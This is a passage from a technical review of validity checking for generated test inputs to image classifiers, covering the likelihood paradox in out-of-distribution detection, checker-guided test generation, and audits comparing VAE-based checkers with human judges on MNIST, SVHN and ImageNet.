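Density checkers rely on the assumption that a model trained on one kind of picture gives other kinds a lower density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this is often false. They trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10. A flow transforms a picture into latent coordinates by reversible steps, so a program can calculate the picture's density exactly. They reported densities in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density,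 divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10's test images averaged 3.464 bits, while SVHN's pictures of house numbers averaged 2.389. Since pictures in both datasets have 3,072 pixel values, the model gave a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

The same thing happened with clothes and digits. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST gave that dataset's test images 2.958 bits and MNIST digits 1.833. PixelCNN and a VAE produced the same reversals, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. Images of a single colour scored best, at 0.589 bits under the CIFAR-10 model. The effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than SVHN images. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) reported the same failures independently.

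A common measure of such checkers is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution picture gets a better score than a randomly chosen outside one. Random guessing gives 0.5. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured an AUROC of 0.095 for PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outside data. A tester can't fix this by reversing the rule, because the original rule is correct on other pairs of datasets.

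Part of the explanation is that house numbers vary less than photographs of animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the difference in average log-density as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{H\,(\Sigma_{\text{SVHN}} - \Sigma_{\text{CIFAR}})\big\},$$

where each $\Sigma$ is a dataset's covariance matrix (its spread around the average picture) and $H$ is the curvature of the log-density there. The two datasets have nearly the same average picture. SVHN has the smaller variance in all three colour channels, and the log-density curves downwards as one moves away from the average, so two negative quantities multiply to a positive one. In their phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a restricted kind of flow they could show that this holds whatever parameters training produces. The approximation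 is crude, but it makes a prediction that they confirmed: fading a picture towards grey raises its likelihood.

Ren and colleagues found that in their FashionMNIST model, the likelihood of an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its proportion of black pixels. As an invented example of how the background can outweigh the object, suppose the model predicts each black background pixel with probability 0.99, which adds 0.0145 bits, and each clothing pixel with probability 0.05, which adds 4.3 bits. A shirt with 300 background and 484 clothing pixels then averages 2.67 bits per pixel. The model gives a digit's stroke pixels a probability of only 0.02, or 5.6 bits each, but there are just 184 of them, so the digit averages 1.34 bits per pixel. The digit gets the higher likelihood because most of its pixels are background.

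More training wouldn't remove the problem. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (a different pair from DANDI's authors), build on an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem used to explain the failure. If $P$ is the training distribution, $Q$ the outside one and $P_\theta$ the model, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log P_\theta] = D(Q\|P_\theta) - D(P\|P_\theta) + \mathbb{H}(Q) - \mathbb{H}(P),$$

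where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, a measure of how varied and unpredictable the pictures are. A density checker needs the left side to be positive. A perfect model makes $D(P\|P_\theta)$ zero, and the left side is still negative if the training pictures are sufficiently more varied than the outside ones.

Dola and colleagues chose MNIST and SVHN for their study because models trained on these datasets do not show the flaw. That was a sound decision, but it means somebody testing a CIFAR-10 classifier can take little reassurance from their error rates.

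### Repairs, and where they stand

Ren and colleagues proposed cancelling the background. They train a second model on copies of the training pictures in which they have replaced some pixel values at random, usually between 10% and 20% of them. The noise destroys the objects, so this model learns little beyond general statistics such as how much of a picture is black. The score is the log-likelihood ratio,

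$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)},$$

with $p_\theta$ the ordinary model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model. If both describe the background equally well, its contribution drops out. The AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objects that the method depends on that "if", and that it brings two extra settings to tune. Ren and colleagues tuned theirs on a third dataset of outside pictures, though they say simulated ones can serve. A related repair uses image compression to estimate the background term, because the likelihoods of these models closely track how well a simple compressor shrinks the picture.

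Another proposal is to reject pictures whose density is too high as well as too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, explain the idea with a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions. Its density is greatest at the centre, but there is so little volume near the centre that practically every sample lies in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the density at the centre is about $10^{667}$ times that in the shell, and still no sample ever comes from there. Likewise, a model trained on CIFAR-10 doesn't generate house numbers, despite the high density it gives them. Samples come from the typical set, where the log-density is close to its average. The test therefore accepts a batch of $M$ inputs if

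$$\left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \mathbb{H} \right| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\mathbb{H}$ is the model's entropy, estimated as the average of $-\log p$ over the training set, and $\epsilon$ comes from repeatedly resampling valid pictures that they kept out of training. This rejects the plain grey image that a simple threshold would rank first. It detected the outside data in several of the difficult pairs, but performance on the same pair of datasets varied drastically from one generative model to another. The test also cannot detect outside pictures whose typical set lies within the model's own. Averaging over a batch makes it more sensitive, which is of little use to a tester who has to accept or reject each generated picture separately.

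*WAIC, but Why?* combined several models and penalised images on which their densities disagreed. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* describes this method as working well in practice, but Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.221 for it on FashionMNIST against MNIST.

Researchers were still treating the flaw as an open problem in 2026. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises the existing repairs for reducing everything the model has learned to one or a few numbers. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models mostly detect outside data better than fully trained ones. Kim and Yoon add random noise to each input before the flow scores it, and add more if the input's features are unlike those of the training pictures. Noise raises entropy,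 which by the identity above lowers the likelihood of outside pictures. In their tests on ten pairs of datasets, the method put the likelihoods in the intuitive order. It worked about as well when they gave the flow only the noise, without the picture. This suggests that the flow contributes very little and that the comparison of features, which sets the amount of noise, distinguishes the pictures.

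Other recent work moves away from the density of raw pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) estimates likelihood over learned features. *Zero Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models* (2025) uses large general-purpose generative models, with near-perfect results on some benchmarks and clearly weaker results on others.

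Even a near-perfect AUROC between two datasets is little evidence of how well a detector will work on generated tests, which start as valid pictures and move away from them. Ren and colleagues found evidence that inputs closer to the training data are harder to detect when they trained models on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tried to detect classes discovered later. The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to only 0.755, and detection was worse for bacteria that were genetically closer to those in the training data (the correlation between distance and AUROC was 0.57).

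### Steering a generator with a checker

A checker can do more than filter finished tests. If its score is differentiable, a generator can follow the gradient of that score and look for failures among plausible pictures from the start. Dola and colleagues did this with DeepXplore, which already changes a picture by gradient ascent on an objective that rewards disagreement between networks and new neuron activations. They added the VAE's reconstruction probability with a weight $w$:

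$$\text{objective}(x) = \text{objective}_{\text{DeepXplore}}(x) + w \cdot p(x).$$

In each iteration the program computes the gradient of this sum with respect to the pixels, applies DeepXplore's limits on what may change, and takes a small step. If the networks then disagree and $p(x)$ is above the validity threshold, it saves the picture and moves to the next seed. Otherwise it tries again, giving up after 30 iterations. A large $w$ would keep the picture ordinary but make failures hard to find, while a small one would have no effect. Dola and colleagues therefore tried a range of weights and kept the best.

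For comparison, they ran plain DeepXplore with the VAE as a filter, so that it too kept searching until it found an accepted test or ran out of iterations. Both versions started from the same 200 seeds for each of eight networks. The steered version found 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The average time to produce one fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. (Dividing the total running time by the total number of valid tests gives 5.6 and 2.2 minutes, a similar improvement.)

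The gain varied widely between networks. On the smallest MNIST network, plain DeepXplore found one valid test from 200 seeds and the steered version found 29, while on the largest the numbers were 29 and 52. On SVHN, the steered version took longer to run for every network, and for one of them the time per valid test rose slightly, from 5.4 to 5.7 minutes. Most seeds still produced no valid test. The method also requires gradients, so it can't be used in generators that have access only to the network's outputs.

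### The same VAE steered the search and judged the result

Dola and colleagues state that they measured validity with the same VAE that was part of the objective. Their finding that the steered generator produces only valid tests is therefore true by construction, since the program discards everything else. The factor of 5.6 compares how often two searches produce inputs that pass the VAE's check, and one of those searches was maximising the VAE's score. This is good evidence that gradient ascent works but weak evidence that the pictures are better tests, because a search that maximises a score also finds pictures whose scores are too high. Nguyen and colleagues produced their fooling images in the same way, by maximising a classifier's confidence.

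Zhang and colleagues ran a more independent check. For each kind of change, they steered DeepXplore and DLFuzz with whichever of four checkers had agreed best with people, and then asked people to judge the new tests. For DeepXplore's occlusion on MNIST, that checker was DeepKNN, whose own acceptance rate rose from 81% to 100%, again by construction. The other checkers' acceptance rates changed little, from 2% to 3% for DAIV, from 25% to 30% for PixelCNN++, and from 32% to 30% for DeepSVDD. People accepted 96% of the original tests and 98% of the steered ones.

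Across the eight combinations of dataset and generator, the largest gain by human judgement was ten percentage points, for lighting changes to driving pictures (75% to 85%), and four combinations showed no gain. The gains were small partly because people already accepted most of the unsteered tests. This raises a further problem with the factor of 5.6, because if DAIV wrongly rejects many readable digits, as its 2% acceptance rate for occluded digits suggests, much of the improvement on MNIST may have come from making already readable pictures acceptable to the VAE.

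The circularity would matter less in a design that Dola and colleagues suggest for future systems, in which the checker screens inputs to the deployed network and returns an error for any it rejects. Because the network would never receive rejected inputs, it makes sense to test it only on accepted ones, whether or not people would consider them valid. The checker would need separate tests on a much wider range of pictures, including readable ones that it might reject.

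## How many reported failures survive a validity check?

Researchers who re-ran existing test generators and checked the results found that the share of valid tests ranged from none to all, sometimes for the same generator on the same dataset. Two of the main audits checked validity with programs that estimate how likely an image is under the training data. A third also asked people what the images showed, and the people often disagreed with the programs.

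### What a VAE rejected

Dola and colleagues ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic on four MNIST and four SVHN networks, whose accuracy on ordinary test images ranged from 94.69% to 99.08%. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 randomly chosen test images per dataset, while DeepConcolic started from a single image and searched for up to 12 hours. The VAE checker described earlier rejected 42% of the generated tests on average.

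Few of the individual results are close to 42%. The VAE rejected every DeepConcolic test on all eight networks. For DeepXplore on MNIST, it rejected more than 90% of the occlusion tests on every network and less than 1% of the blackout tests. It rejected 94% of the lighting tests on one MNIST network, 63% on another and less than 1% on the other two. It rejected 36% to 46% of the DLFuzz tests on three MNIST networks, less than 1% on the fourth, and 9% to 20% on SVHN.

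The average depends heavily on which tools and changes go into it. If the three DeepXplore changes, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic all counted equally, DeepConcolic would contribute 20 of the 42 points, and its tests came from very few starting images. The low figure for blackout is also weak evidence that its tests are valid, because blackout can turn one digit into another and a likelihood check doesn't test for that.

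When Dola and colleagues repeated the count with PixelCNN++, it rejected fewer of DeepXplore's tests than the VAE had, but far more of DLFuzz's. The share of DLFuzz tests rejected rose to more than 60% on SVHN. On MNIST it was 100%, even for the network where the VAE had rejected less than 1%. A likely explanation is that MNIST backgrounds are almost entirely black and DLFuzz adds faint noise, so hundreds of slightly grey pixels can together give an image a very low density.

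### Invalid tests also raise coverage

All three generators try to increase neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate. Dola and colleagues compared the coverage of valid and invalid tests on this measure and three finer ones:

- *k-multisection neuron coverage* divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into $k$ equal bins (100 here), and gives the share of bins that the tests reach.
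- *Neuron boundary coverage* looks only outside that range, and gives the share of regions above or below it that the tests reach.
- *Strong neuron activation coverage* does the same for the regions above the range only.

Eight networks, three generators and four measures gave 96 comparisons. In 72% of them, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones. In a quarter of them, adding the invalid tests raised total coverage by more than 10%.

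The 72% includes 32 comparisons for DeepConcolic, which produced no valid tests, so its invalid tests could not have lower coverage than valid ones. In the published coverage figures, invalid tests matched or beat valid ones in 27 of DeepXplore's 32 comparisons but only 11 of DLFuzz's, and in five of those 11 neither group covered anything. Without DeepConcolic, the overall share falls to 38 of 64, or 59%.

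The groups also differ in size, and more tests generally reach more bins. On the MNIST network where less than 1% of DLFuzz's tests were invalid, the invalid tests reached 1.6% of the bins, compared with 47.5% for the valid ones. One smaller comparison uses groups of equal size, the first 100 valid and the first 100 invalid tests, on a network with 52 neurons. For DeepXplore, the valid tests activated 36 neurons, the invalid ones 35, and both together 42, so adding the invalid tests raised coverage from 69% to 81%. For DLFuzz, adding the invalid tests activated no further neurons. Another 100 valid DeepXplore tests might have activated some of the same six additional neurons, so running them would have been a useful control.

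The evidence is still good enough to show that coverage can't separate valid tests from invalid ones. The two boundary measures even give higher scores to a generator that strays from the training data, because they count only outputs that no training picture produced. The extra coverage is worthless if the pictures the VAE rejected are ruined, but if they are readable digits with slightly grey backgrounds, the tests have exercised the network in a way that a developer might well care about.

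### Filtering failures during the search

*Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (Berend, 2021) put an out-of-distribution detector inside the testing loop. The generator applied eight common geometric and colour changes to training images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The detector, Outlier Exposure, learns from both in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples. Berend set its threshold at the 99th percentile of the training images' scores, so it would reject about 1% of them. A changed image that the network still classified correctly returned to the seed pool if it raised coverage and the detector accepted it. A misclassified image counted as a failure only if the detector accepted it.

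Berend ran this with neuron coverage as the guide and again with k-multisection coverage, and compared the counts with those from ordinary testing.

| Dataset and guiding measure | Failures, before | Failures, after | Change | Correctly classified, before | Correctly classified, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, neuron coverage | 24,646 | 10,983 | −55.4% | 1,113 | 425 | −61.8% |
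| CIFAR-10, k-multisection | 3,656 | 3,299 | −9.8% | 59,255 | 58,932 | −0.5% |
| MNIST, neuron coverage | 12,332 | 10,757 | −12.8% | 999 | 208 | −79.2% |
| MNIST, k-multisection | 2,395 | 2,210 | −7.7% | 16,370 | 16,413 | +0.3% |

The paper's headline figure, that the method filters out up to 55.44% of failures, comes from one of the four settings. In the other three, about nine failures in ten survived. Berend attributes the difference between the guides to the finer grain of k-multisection coverage. Perhaps a small change to a picture is often enough to reach a new bin, so the search keeps many pictures that are close to their seeds, whereas activating a new neuron may take a larger change.

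The "after" columns reflect both the removal of tests and a change in the search, because the detector also determines which pictures return to the seed pool. On MNIST, the number of correctly classified tests under k-multisection coverage rose by 43, which removing tests alone can't do.

Under neuron coverage, the detector removed a larger share of the correctly classified tests than of the failures on both datasets. On MNIST, failures rose from 93% of all tests before filtering to 98% after. This is evidence against the idea that most failures on generated tests occur only because the pictures are unlike the training data. However, nobody looked at the pictures, so it is unknown how many of the surviving failures, or of the discarded ones, were real mistakes.

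### What people saw in the same kinds of test

Riccio and Tonella checked validity with both programs and people. They collected failures from five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad adds a random amount to one latent coordinate of a generative model, while Feature Perturbations alters the outputs of a generative model's early layers. DeepJanus turns a digit into a vector drawing and moves the points that control its curves.

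Each generator supplied 100 failures for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all made from seed images of the digit 5. For ImageNet, every generator except DeepJanus supplied 20 made from pictures of pizza. DeepJanus was left out because there was no good way to draw complex photographs as vector graphics. Two automatic checkers were used to check the resulting 1,080 pictures. They were DAIV, which is Dola and colleagues' VAE design, and SelfOracle, with its false-alarm rate set to 0.01%.

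The human judges were 220 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, two for each picture. Every survey included one picture with an obvious answer, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the answers of anyone who got it wrong. The digit surveys used the answer options described earlier. For ImageNet, the judges chose between the expected class, the class that the network had predicted, another real-world object, and no real-world object. Riccio and Tonella left a picture out of the human results if its two judges disagreed about whether it was valid.

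All figures in the table are percentages. The last column is the share of pictures that judges found valid, multiplied by the share of valid pictures that kept their label. It roughly estimates what share of reported failures were true failures, among the pictures on which the judges agreed.

| Dataset | Generator | Accepted by DAIV | Accepted by SelfOracle | Pictures on which judges agreed | Valid, according to judges | Valid pictures that kept their label | True failures (product) |
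|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35 | 35 | 93 | 81 | 92 | 75 |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37 | 85 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 97 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 58 | 58 |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90 | 100 | 94 | 99 | 54 | 53 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 93 | 93 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51 | 99 | 68 | 77 | 79 | 61 |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 73 | 96 | 50 | 48 |
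| SVHN | Sinvad | 100 | 100 | 74 | 90 | 9 | 8 |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99 | 100 | 75 | 81 | 46 | 37 |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0 | 1 | 76 | 61 | 9 | 5 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 94 | 85 |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 100 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 83 | 50 |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

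On MNIST, the human judges nearly reversed DAIV's ranking. DAIV accepted 37% of DLFuzz's tests, but the judges found all of DLFuzz's tests valid and 99% still recognisable as a 5. DAIV accepted at least 90% of the tests from Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, and the judges agreed that these were valid digits, but little more than half were still 5s. Discarding every test that DAIV rejected would have removed most of DLFuzz's failures, nearly all of them real, and kept about 80 reported failures from Sinvad and Feature Perturbations in which the network may have classified the new digit correctly.

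On SVHN too, label changes rule out more reported failures than unreadable pictures do. The judges found 81% of the tests valid on average, but only 38% of the valid ones kept their label. Both checkers accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers and the judges accepted 90%, but only 9% of those the judges accepted were still a 5. About one in twelve of Sinvad's reported failures was therefore a true failure.

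DeepXplore produced invalid tests because its lighting change made some pictures almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella point out that pixel-level tools either set no limit on the total change or limit only each step, so many small permitted steps can together ruin a picture.

The result for DLFuzz on SVHN is harder to explain. Its noise left 96% of the pictures readable, yet half of them no longer counted as a 5. House-number photographs sometimes include neighbouring digits, and some judges may have named one of those. Some of the original pictures may also have been hard to read. Showing the judges unaltered house numbers would have revealed how many labels were lost because of the dataset rather than the generators.

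### Why the percentages differ so much

DLFuzz on MNIST shows how much depends on the checker. The share of its tests that count as valid is:

- 0% according to PixelCNN++, for all four of Dola and colleagues' networks;
- 54% to 64% according to their VAE for three of the networks, and more than 99% for the fourth;
- 37% according to the same VAE design in Riccio and Tonella's experiment;
- 85% according to SelfOracle;
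- 100% according to people.

Riccio and Tonella's later comparison between checkers and judges implies somewhat higher figures, at least 40% for the VAE and 99% for SelfOracle. DLFuzz's developers also inspected their failing images and found none that had changed identity, which is consistent with the human result. DAIV and PixelCNN++ measured likelihood rather than readability, and the two rates are not interchangeable.

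Even the same checker design gave different results in the two audits. Riccio and Tonella used only 5s as seeds, retrained the VAE and tested a network with different weights. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap. The network clearly matters, since Dola and colleagues' figures for DLFuzz range from less than 1% to 46% across MNIST networks. A generator keeps changing a picture until the network fails, so the size of the change depends partly on how robust the network is.

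The invalid rate also depends on the type of change made to the input. DeepXplore's invalid rate on MNIST could be less than 1% or more than 90%, depending on whether the tool blacks out small squares or covers a rectangle. An overall rate for the tool mostly reflects the mix of changes the experimenters chose.

The dataset affected people's judgments and the checkers' results differently. People judged 81% of tests valid on SVHN and 96% on MNIST, probably because SVHN's small, blurry house numbers are harder to read. The checkers accepted every test on ImageNet, including Sinvad's incoherent patchworks of ordinary textures. This partly explains why checkers accepted 84% of tests overall in Riccio and Tonella's study, while Dola and colleagues' VAE accepted 58%. Another reason is that Riccio and Tonella included test generators built on generative models, whose images nearly always pass.

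The rule for handling disagreement between judges can change the validity rate even when the pictures and the judges' answers stay the same. Suppose each judge independently has an 80% chance of accepting any given picture. Two judges will both accept 64% of the pictures, both reject 4% and disagree about 32%. Discarding the disagreements gives a validity rate of 64/68, or 94%, while counting them as invalid gives 64%. A majority vote of three judges gives 90%.

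The treatment of disputed pictures matters most for SVHN, where Riccio and Tonella discarded between 24% and 32% of each generator's pictures. Their definition of validity requires that a person can confidently assign a label, so one could reasonably count disputed pictures as invalid. Doing so lowers the average validity rate on SVHN from 81% to 59%, and the average share of true failures from 32% to 23%. On MNIST, the validity rate falls only from 96% to 92%.

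The study's size also limits what we can conclude from it. A small change to one stroke can turn a 5 into a 6 or an 8, but a 1 or a 0 might behave differently, so the results for 5s may not apply to other digits. The ImageNet results come from one class out of 1,000, with 20 pictures per tool. Sinvad's 60% on ImageNet is six of the ten pictures on which the judges agreed, and its 83% for label preservation is five of those six. Feature Perturbations scored 20 out of 20, but its true rate could still be about 83%. The large differences on MNIST and SVHN, such as 99% against 58%, are much more reliable, though they also come from one network per task.

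### Do newer tools report validity?

Many reported failures do not survive a validity check. The survey of coverage-guided testing by Guo and colleagues, which covers work up to April 2025, lists 36 studies that count failures or report the proportion of tests that fail. It also lists 18 studies with an automatic validity check and 18 with a manual one, and some studies are on both lists. Of the 36 studies that report failures, 16 appear on neither validity list.

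The automatic checks often don't assess the validity of individual inputs. Some measure the average pixel distance between tests and seeds. Others use the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures in a network's feature space. Both give one number for a whole collection, so they can't show which failures to discard, or how many. Arif and colleagues use a related score, the Kernel Inception Distance, as a stand-in for validity in their tool for testing combinations of changes. They report that pictures with equal scores may or may not be identifiable, and they let the user decide what severity is acceptable.

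A comparison that counts only failures can favour a generator that produces invalid inputs. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025), Sinvad reached a defect detection rate of 100%, but some of its inputs were invalid, such as completely black images.

Some recent work does use human judges. *DiffGAN* (2024) uses a generator to look for inputs on which two networks disagree. It counts a picture as valid if two of three evaluators accept it, and it discards pictures whose structural similarity score is below a threshold the researchers chose by inspecting pictures. They acknowledge that this filter may remove a few valid tests and keep some invalid ones. Weissl and colleagues let evaluators answer "unsure" and report the share of those answers as a separate ambiguity score. This is better than discarding tests on which evaluators disagree, because a reader can see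 how many tests were doubtful and apply a stricter or looser rule.

Human validation can also change how productive a generator appears. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, two assessors accepted 11 of 25 MNIST failures (44%) from the unrestricted version of a latent-space generator. That version used 42 seeds for every accepted failure. Keeping the latent coordinates closer to their average raised the acceptance rate to 80%. With only 25 images, the true acceptance rate for the unrestricted version could easily be anywhere from about 25% to 65%.

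FuzzInsight (2026) shows how far test generation has outgrown validity checking. Vekariya and colleagues report 1,539,109 misclassified images from four datasets, including 923,289 from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network had correctly classified 7,400 CIFAR-100 test images, which were available as seeds, so there are about 125 reported failures per available seed. The paper includes examples that are still easy to read, such as a house number 6 that the network labels as a 5.

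The paper gives no overall validity rate, though the accompanying data include a sample of the failures and a validity assessment report. Vekariya and colleagues left out CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution can make generated failures hard for people to recognise, but CIFAR-100 has the same resolution. If people judged a random sample of 400 of the 1.5 million pictures, they could estimate the share of true failures in the whole collection to within about five percentage points.

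## Do automatic validity checkers agree with people?

Riccio and Tonella compared DAIV and SelfOracle, the two VAE-based checkers in their audit, with the crowdworkers who had judged the same pictures. The checkers reached the same verdict as people 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. Yet on MNIST and ImageNet, neither checker rejected a single picture that people had found invalid. Adding up the published counts for each dataset gives these totals:

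| Dataset | Checker | Invalid pictures it rejected | Valid pictures it rejected | Accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DAIV | 0 of 19 | 138 of 459 (30%) | 67% | 96% |
| MNIST | SelfOracle | 0 of 19 | 60 of 459 (13%) | 83% | 96% |
| SVHN | DAIV | 40 of 70 (57%) | 78 of 296 (26%) | 70% | 81% |
| SVHN | SelfOracle | 29 of 70 (41%) | 47 of 296 (16%) | 76% | 81% |
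| ImageNet | DAIV | 0 of 6 | 0 of 64 | 91% | 91% |
| ImageNet | SelfOracle | 0 of 6 | 0 of 64 | 91% | 91% |

A program that accepted every picture would have agreed with people more often than either checker on MNIST and SVHN, and just as often on ImageNet. Riccio and Tonella averaged over generators instead of pooling the pictures, so some of their figures differ slightly from these. By their method, a program that accepts everything agrees with people 88% of the time, ten percentage points more than the checkers.

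### Why accuracy misleads when most inputs are valid

Let $q$ be the share of pictures that people find valid, $r$ the share of those valid pictures that a checker wrongly rejects, and $c$ the share of invalid pictures that it catches. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = q(1-r) + (1-q)\,c.$$

Accepting everything makes $r$ and $c$ zero, so its accuracy is simply $q$. A checker that rejects any valid pictures does better only if

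$$\frac{c}{r} > \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

On MNIST the right-hand side is 459/19, or about 24, so a checker that wrongly rejects 4% of the readable digits would have to catch nearly every invalid one to break even. On SVHN the ratio has to exceed 4.2, but DAIV reached only 2.2 and SelfOracle 2.6.

A tester could reasonably care less about a checker's accuracy than about the share of invalid tests among those it keeps, since generators can easily replace a lost quarter of the valid ones. Both checkers lowered that share on SVHN, from 19% to 12% with DAIV and to 14% with SelfOracle. On MNIST, every picture they removed was valid, so the share rose from 4.0% to 5.6% with DAIV and to 4.5% with SelfOracle.

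Most of the gain on SVHN came from DeepJanus, the generator that redraws digits as vector graphics. DAIV rejected all 76 DeepJanus house numbers on which the judges agreed, although people could read 46 of them. SelfOracle rejected 75, and the one it accepted was unreadable. Across the other generators and all three datasets, people found 65 pictures invalid. DAIV caught ten of these, all house numbers from DeepXplore, and SelfOracle caught none. DAIV rejected 10 of DeepXplore's 16 invalid house numbers (63%) and 31 of its 52 valid ones (60%), so it barely distinguished the two groups.

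### Unfamiliar backgrounds and familiar textures

DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits on which the judges agreed, apparently because the checkers tend to reject readable digits on lightened backgrounds. The checkers have similar trouble with DeepJanus's house numbers because these keep the outline of the digit but are black and white, unlike the colour photographs in SVHN.

The opposite error, accepting Sinvad's meaningless patchworks, arises because ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns to rebuild almost anything. DAIV uses a dataset of invalid pictures to help reject such inputs. Riccio and Tonella chose CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities' faces, but the VAE could rebuild many of these too. The scores for ImageNet and CelebA overlapped so much that no threshold separated them well.

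Both checkers made both kinds of error on DeepXplore's digits, of which people found 18 unreadable and 75 readable. They accepted all 18 unreadable digits, while DAIV rejected 65 of the readable ones and SelfOracle rejected 60. Some of the unreadable digits were almost completely black, and a VAE trained on pictures that are mostly black can probably reconstruct them easily. Adjusting SelfOracle's threshold can't fix both errors, because any threshold strict enough to reject even one of the 18 would still reject at least the same 60 readable digits.

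Zhang and colleagues found similar errors with a wider range of checkers. They asked people whether a driving picture could have come from real driving and showed the road clearly enough to steer by. People rejected all 100 of Sinvad's driving pictures because they were too blurred. DAIV and DeepSVDD accepted all 100, and DeepKNN accepted 99. PixelCNN++ rejected 75 of them, but it also rejected all 100 of DLFuzz's, all of which people accepted.

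Zhang and colleagues tested four checkers on two datasets, and only one of the eight combinations was more accurate than accepting every input. DeepSVDD on driving pictures scored 76.6%, against 75.0% for accepting everything. DeepKNN on MNIST was less accurate than accepting everything but looks more useful as a filter, since it caught 38 of 81 invalid digits (47%) and rejected 95 of 419 valid ones (23%). Human verdicts can also vary greatly between experiments. Zhang and colleagues' judges found 48 of Sinvad's 100 MNIST digits invalid, whereas Riccio and Tonella's judges found none invalid among the 96 on which they agreed. The two teams ran Sinvad separately, so the pictures were probably different.

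### A checker trained on human judgments

Riccio and Tonella suggested giving checkers information about meaning, possibly collected from people. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) did this in *DEEPNAQQAL* by treating validity as an ordinary classification task. Their checker, DeepNaqqal, starts from VGG16, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet. They replaced its output layer with one that has two outputs, valid and invalid, and trained only the new layer, using generated failures that people had labelled.

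Maryam and colleagues reused the digit pictures and human labels from the 2023 audit. For ImageNet, they generated 480 new pictures and recruited 96 more crowdworkers. They trained the checker on 70% of the pictures, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results of seven runs. Invalid examples were scarce, so they made more for training by slightly cropping, rotating or recolouring the existing ones. They kept an altered copy only if the network under test still misclassified it, because the checker is meant to judge reported failures.

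The researchers compared DeepNaqqal with three likelihood-based checkers and three vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and answer in words. The last three columns of the table show results from a harder test, in which they trained DeepNaqqal on all but one generator and tested it on the one left out. Each figure is the percentage of pictures on which the checker agreed with people.

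| Checker | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet | MNIST, new generator | SVHN, new generator | ImageNet, new generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0 | 85.9 | 96.1 | 96.0 | 81.9 | 92.9 |
| DAIV | 67.7 | 70.1 | 94.7 | 67.0 | 70.3 | 93.9 |
| SelfOracle | 83.4 | 75.9 | 93.9 | 83.0 | 76.2 | 92.8 |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 82.6 | 79.5 | 88.7 |
| LLaVA | 66.7 | 61.0 | 86.7 | 66.2 | 60.6 | 85.8 |
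| GPT-4o | 77.7 | 68.2 | 89.6 | 77.9 | 68.0 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2 | 75.2 | 92.2 | 78.3 | 76.6 | 92.0 |
| Accepting everything (calculated) | 96.0 | 80.9 | about 95 | 95.9 | 81.0 | about 94 |

The last row is not in the paper. For the digits, it can be calculated from the 2023 counts, because the test sets keep the original proportion of valid pictures. DeepNaqqal is the only checker that beats the last row on MNIST or SVHN. Its margin on MNIST is two percentage points, or about three of the roughly 144 test pictures.

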